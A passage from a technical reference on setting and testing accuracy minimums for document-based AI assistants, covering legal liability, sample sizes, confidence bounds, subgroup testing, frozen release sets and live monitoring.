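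Internal assistants can have a lower minimum, because employees know the company and can ask a colleague when an answer looks odd. The greater danger is that the assistant will answer questions the documents don't cover. In the company cases that Miao and colleagues collected, even the best model declined fewer than half of the questions it should have declined. If 2% of uncaught faulty answers do harm, and the limit is ten harmful answers in 10,000, the minimum is 95% for customers, assuming they catch no faulty answers, and 90% for staff, assuming they catch half. Staff questions about pay, dismissal or safety need the 95% minimum or a referral to a person.

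### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life. The Act tasks the European Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks, and it requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. These statements could be valuable if providers also include the scoring rule.

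Article 15 doesn't apply to most knowledge assistants because they aren't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not a law firm's research tool. It includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, but not a chatbot that explains the rules. Some medical software counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device. Assistants for news, customer service and expenses are not on the list.

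EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Ordinary liability law already applies, and a German court used it against Google in May 2026. Two related publishing companies in Munich had found that Google suggested searching for one of their names with the word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results. It said the business was known for dishonest practices and described how it trapped customers in subscriptions. Google's system had confused the business with other companies. The regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

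Search engines in Germany normally have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because they merely show what others have written. The court held that an AI Overview is different because it presents the results in Google's own words and structure. It gave most weight to claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The summary's first source, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers at all. Such claims are called unsourced when a knowledge assistant makes them, and the court attributed them to Google.

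Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court ruled that Google was liable even if users could check, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The court added that the summaries would be far less useful if people had to check every link. A company may therefore allow for users' checks when it estimates harm, but it can't rely on them as a legal defense.

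The court also noted that, without contacting anybody, Google could have compared the summary with its source pages, which is what a groundedness check does. The judges did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and a similar summary was still appearing eight days later.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the court's theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. The ruling may not last. It is an interim injunction from a lower court, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported in June that Google was set to appeal. If the ruling stands, a high average score will be little help to a company in this position, because this kind of liability doesn't depend on fault and concerns the particular statement. The court also found that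 the AI Act did not apply, since it would only have let the publishers complain to a regulator, in addition to their existing rights.

### Proposed minimums

The minimums below are this reference's proposal, and no regulator or industry body has adopted them. They are calculated with the formula for tolerated harms, and an answer counts as faulty if it breaks the scoring rule or omits an essential fact. The shares are assumptions, because nobody has measured them well in any of the five uses.

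| Use | Harms tolerated in 10,000 answers | Faulty answers that would do harm | Harmful faults that users catch | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Medicine | 5 | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| News | 10 | 2% | None | 95% |
| Public services | 10 | 5% | None | 98% |
| Customer service | 10 | 2% | None | 95% |
| Internal company search | 10 | 2% | 50% | 90% |

The 95% minimum for law is the most fragile because it depends on lawyers opening nearly every source. If they caught only half the harmful faults, the minimum would rise to 99%. A firm that can't enforce this checking should use 99%. For long documents such as the LAB memos, the 95% minimum applies only to material hallucinations, because no system yet comes close to 95% for completeness.

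Each minimum refers to the true rate rather than a judge's score, and must be paired with a minimum for coverage. The errors in the fourth column below block a release regardless of the score, and the tolerated number of harms excludes any harm they cause.

| Use | Proposed minimum | Scoring rule | Errors never allowed | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 95% of answers | Support and truth; a rule of law without a source fails | An invented case or statute; an overruled case given as current law; a deadline later than the real one | A lawyer opens every cited authority before relying on it |
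| Medicine | 99% of answers | Strict groundedness for patient notes; support and truth for general questions, with a second check for warnings | A dose above the safe maximum; a missed allergy; another patient's details | A clinician compares the answer with the record or guideline before acting |
| News | 95% of answers, with breaking news scored separately | Strict groundedness in sources that editors have approved, and truth in a sample | An invented quotation; an accusation against a named person or company that no source makes; wrong voting information | An editor reviews answers about accusations, elections and breaking news |
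| Public services | 98% of answers | Support and truth, with every condition that could change the result | A deadline later than the real one; telling people they owe nothing when they may owe tax; another nation's rule | Specialists verify the most common answers after every rule change, and users can reach an adviser |
| Company assistants | 95% for customers, 90% for staff | Strict groundedness for company rules; common knowledge is exempt | A refund, price or right that the policy doesn't give; unsafe instructions for a product | The owner of each policy verifies the most common answers, and customers can reach a person |

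## Testing whether a system meets its minimum score

The proposed minimums refer to an assistant's true rate over all the questions people will ask it, but a test covers only a small sample of them. Suppose a company requires 95% and its assistant's true rate is 94%. If the company releases the assistant whenever it gets at least 95 of 100 random test questions right, the assistant has about a 44% chance of being released despite falling short of the minimum.

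### The pass rule

A safer rule uses the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true rate that is still plausible given the test result. With 95% confidence, this means that an assistant with a lower true rate would get a result this good less than 5% of the time. The assistant passes only if the bound reaches the minimum. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, express the same idea as a formal test. They assume that the model fails too often, and certify it only if the data reject that assumption. (Their version also allows for the judge's errors.)

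The arithmetic is simplest when a test finds no faults. If 1% of an assistant's answers are faulty, the probability that n random answers are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 answers without a fault show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty. If the test is to allow one fault, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

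The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The table gives the test sizes for the minimums proposed earlier.

| Minimum | Answers needed with no fault | With one fault | With two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose a column before the test starts. If it plans for 299 answers, finds one fault and then extends the test to 473, it gives the assistant a second chance to pass. An assistant with a true fault rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

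Small tests also reject many good assistants. An assistant with a fault rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without a fault. To raise its chance of passing to about 80%, the team needs roughly 1,950 answers and can allow up to 12 faults. In a larger test, the measured score can also be closer to the minimum. For a minimum of 95%, the assistant needs 99 sound answers out of 100, but only 962 out of 1,000.

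Many testing tools calculate error bars with a normal approximation, which works badly here. When a test finds no faults, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the test had proved the assistant perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such methods usually make error bars much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The numbers in the table come from the exact binomial formula, which doesn't have this problem.

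### An audit with no errors

*EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026) describes a small question-answering system that runs on an ordinary computer and answers most questions by extracting text from its documents. Two annotators independently checked 300 of its answers and found no unsupported claims, invented names, wrong numbers or dates, invented citations or distortions of the source.

The highest plausible fault rate after this result is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The audit therefore only just supports a minimum of 99%, and a system that gave 10,000 such answers a month could still give 99 ungrounded ones. If the annotators had missed one fault, the highest plausible rate would rise to about 1.6% and the system would fail.

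Nahal warns against taking the result to mean that the system makes no errors in general, because of the sample size and because the documents closely matched the questions. The second reason may matter more. For questions outside the system's usual subjects, Nahal reports how often the system refused and how closely its wording matched the reference answers, but not how many answers lacked support.

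A confidence bound applies only to the kind of questions that the team sampled. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones, according to Executive Gov's summary. A minimum score should refer to accuracy across the broader population, so the test questions should be a random sample of what users ask.

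### Claims and questions that share a source

The sample sizes above assume that results are independent. But claims in the same answer tend to fail together, and so do answers based on the same outdated page.

If each group has m items and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 12 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.2. A team that checks 25 answers has 300 claims, equivalent to only about 94 independent ones. If all 300 pass, the team has shown a claim-level rate of about 97%, rather than the 99% that 300 independent claims would show. If the minimum applies to whole answers, the team needs 299 answers, regardless of how many claims each one contains.

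*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect in widely used tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) 3.05 times as large. The number of questions needed for a given precision grows with the square of that ratio, so DROP's questions gave about as precise a score as 1,000 independent ones would. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 1.88 times as large, so its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

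The MGSM figures imply a correlation of nearly 0.3. If questions about the same company page are correlated to that degree, a test that shows a fault rate below 1%, with no faults found, needs roughly these numbers:

| Questions per page | Questions needed | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 3 | 480 | 160 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 111 |

Writing ten questions about one page is easier than finding nine more pages, but most of the extra questions add little information. A test that finds no faults also can't show how strongly faults cluster, so the team has to use the correlation from an earlier test or assume a high one.

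Judges add uncertainty that more questions can't remove. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined how much results depend on the choice of judge and the prompt's wording. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the error bars should have been about two to three times as wide. As the number of items grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the right value less often, because they narrowed around a result specific to one judge and one prompt.

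### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a company tests its customer assistant on 900 questions in English and 100 in Polish. The assistant answers 98% of the English questions correctly and 80% of the Polish ones. That makes 962 right answers out of 1,000, just enough to pass a 95% minimum under the strict rule, even though Polish-speaking customers get a wrong or incomplete answer one time in five.

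EverydayGPT's results have a similar spread. Nahal reports an average F1 score, based here on word overlap with the reference answer, of 0.226. The score was 0.330 for computer science but 0.076 for natural language processing. Nahal attributes the low scores partly to paraphrasing of technical terms, so the answers may be better than they look, but someone who saw only the average would not know to check them.

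A company should therefore set separate minimums for at least three kinds of group:

- **High-risk topics**, such as doses, deadlines and dismissal, often with a higher minimum than the rest.
- **Languages**, because a model may leave out more, or search less well, in some of them.
- **Questions the documents can't answer**, where the score is the share that the assistant properly declines.

A minimum score for questions the system should decline would stop many releases, since even the best model in Miao and colleagues' company cases declined fewer than half of them. An overall score would hide this if such questions made up 5% of the test.

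Each group needs its own full sample. Requiring an assistant to pass in every group gives a good assistant more chances to fail by bad luck, though it doesn't make it easier for a bad one to pass. The next table is for an assistant that is right 99% of the time in each of five groups, with a minimum of 95% for each.

| Questions per group | Faults allowed per group | Chance of passing one group | Chance of passing all five | Total questions |
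|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 26% | 465 |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 91% | 1,040 |

With the smaller test, this very good assistant would fail about three times out of four. The company has to either pay for about 1,000 marked answers or set fewer separate minimum scores. It makes sense to start with the groups where mistakes do the most harm.

Rare topics need separate sampling. If 1% of a hospital's questions concern doses, a random sample would need about 30,000 questions to include 299 of them. The hospital can instead draw 299 dose questions directly from its logs, then weight them at 1% in the overall score.

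### Getting the same question right every time

A single run can miss the kind of inconsistency that Full Fact found by asking the same questions every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures such inconsistency with easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related tasks. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

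A model passes a family only if it gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. The top five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt but passed only 85.8% of families on average. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% of families, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families and the weakest model 18.6%.

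If Astra's errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few families. A testing team can therefore use repeated attempts to identify the questions an assistant answers unreliably, then fix the relevant page or route those questions to a person.

These rates don't predict how a knowledge assistant will perform. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Repeatability was much worse in business tasks that involved changing records, such as refunds and insurance claims. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 of these tasks 20 times each in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed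 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%, so it trailed Claude Opus 5 by about nine points on single attempts and about 30 points on tasks completed all 20 times.

The arithmetic for claims in an answer also applies to repeated attempts. With an independent 99% chance each time:

| Attempts | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
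| 300 | 5% |

If 100 employees ask about the expenses deadline and the assistant has a 99% chance of answering each one correctly, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the wrong date. For a 95% chance that all 100 get the right date, the assistant needs a 99.95% chance of answering each one correctly.

Adding new questions makes a score more precise than repeating the same ones. In an example where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that getting a second answer to every question reduces the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third. Doubling the number of questions would halve it. A team should spend most of its budget on different questions, and repeat those that many people ask or where a wrong answer could do serious harm. It should run them with the same randomness setting as the live assistant, because changing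 the setting can change the answers.

### Keeping the test frozen

The pass rule works only if the test questions did not influence the assistant. Suppose an assistant fails a 300-question test with six faults. The developers read the six answers, add a line to the prompt for each one, and run the test again. The assistant now scores 100%, but it may still get about 2% of new questions wrong, because the developers fixed only those six questions.

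Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely, even if each test uses new questions. An assistant just short of the minimum has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If ten such versions each face a new test, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 40%. A company that permits five attempts can keep the total risk of a false pass to 5% or less by requiring 99% confidence in each. For a minimum score of 99%, the assistant must then give 459 answers without a fault instead of 299.

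Public testing bodies deal with this by hiding the questions. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* private, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. In a company, someone outside the development team can hold the questions and report only the number of faults in each group. The full sequence is then:

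1. The team writes down the minimums, the scoring rule, the groups, the number of questions and the faults allowed.
2. It divides the questions into a development set, which the developers may use freely, and a release set, which they never see.
3. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the model version, the prompt, the search settings and a copy of the documents.
4. Somebody else runs the release set once, and people mark the answers or check the judge on a sample of them.
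5. If every group passes and no forbidden error has appeared, the company releases exactly the version it tested.
6. If a group fails, the questions that the developers need to see move to the development set, and new ones replace them before the next attempt.

The last step takes the most resources, because each failed test uses up checked questions. It also discourages developers from submitting a version just to see how it does.

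### Watching the live service

A release test can't include questions nobody has thought of yet, and both the documents and the users will change. In March 2026, NIST noted a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use. For a knowledge assistant, the basic method is to take a random sample of live answers each week and have people mark them by the same rule as in the release test. Complaints are also worth reading, but they can't give an error rate because users complain only about mistakes they notice.

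The team also needs to decide in advance how many faults should raise an alarm. Suppose a benefits assistant has a minimum score of 98% and a usual fault rate of 1%, and the team marks 200 answers a week, which takes one person about two days at five minutes each. The team expects two faults in a normal week and sets the alarm at six.

| True fault rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
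| 1% (normal) | 1.6% |
| 2% (at the limit) | 21% |
| 4% | 81% |

False alarms would come about once every 14 months. A sudden jump in the fault rate to 4% would probably set off the alarm within a week, but a slow rise to 2% could go unnoticed for a month or more. A second alarm at 15 faults in any four weeks helps, because it has about a 63% chance of detecting a 2% rate over that period.

To pass the release test, the assistant needs evidence that it meets its minimum. The weekly alarm goes off only when there is evidence that the assistant has fallen below that minimum, so a week without an alarm doesn't prove that it still passes. The company can get a fresh pass or fail by pooling several weeks of samples and recalculating the lower bound, provided nothing important has changed in the meantime. If the assistant makes an error that is never allowed, such as giving a deadline later than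 the real one, the company should stop answers on that subject at once, however low the weekly error count is.

### Testing again after a change

Small changes to a prompt can make an assistant's answers much worse. Commey added a set of general rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, and tested whether its answers cited the supplied passages and contained the required content. The number of answers that passed fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. In the same experiments, stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction, so a team that tested only extraction could have released a worse assistant.

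A drop that large is obvious even with 30 questions, but most drops are smaller. They are easier to detect if the team compares the old and new versions on the same questions. Suppose the old version gets 485 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 475. From the totals alone, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. But the team may find that the versions disagree on only 20 questions, with the new one worse on 15 and better on five. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do at least this badly on those 20 questions only about 2% of the time.

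Some of the disagreement will come from randomness in the answers. *evalci* (2026) points out that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the old version twice shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model | The full release test, in every group, with new questions |
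| The prompt or the search | The old and new versions on the same questions, then the release test before the change goes live |
| A document | Every question linked to the changed rule, plus a random sample of others |
| Nothing that the company knows of | A fixed set of questions every week, because suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing it |

Document changes are the easiest to overlook, because the people who make them often don't work on the assistant. A company that re-tested only after software updates would have missed the new £70 meal limit. The finance team needs its own way to trigger the test, preferably as part of publishing the new rule.
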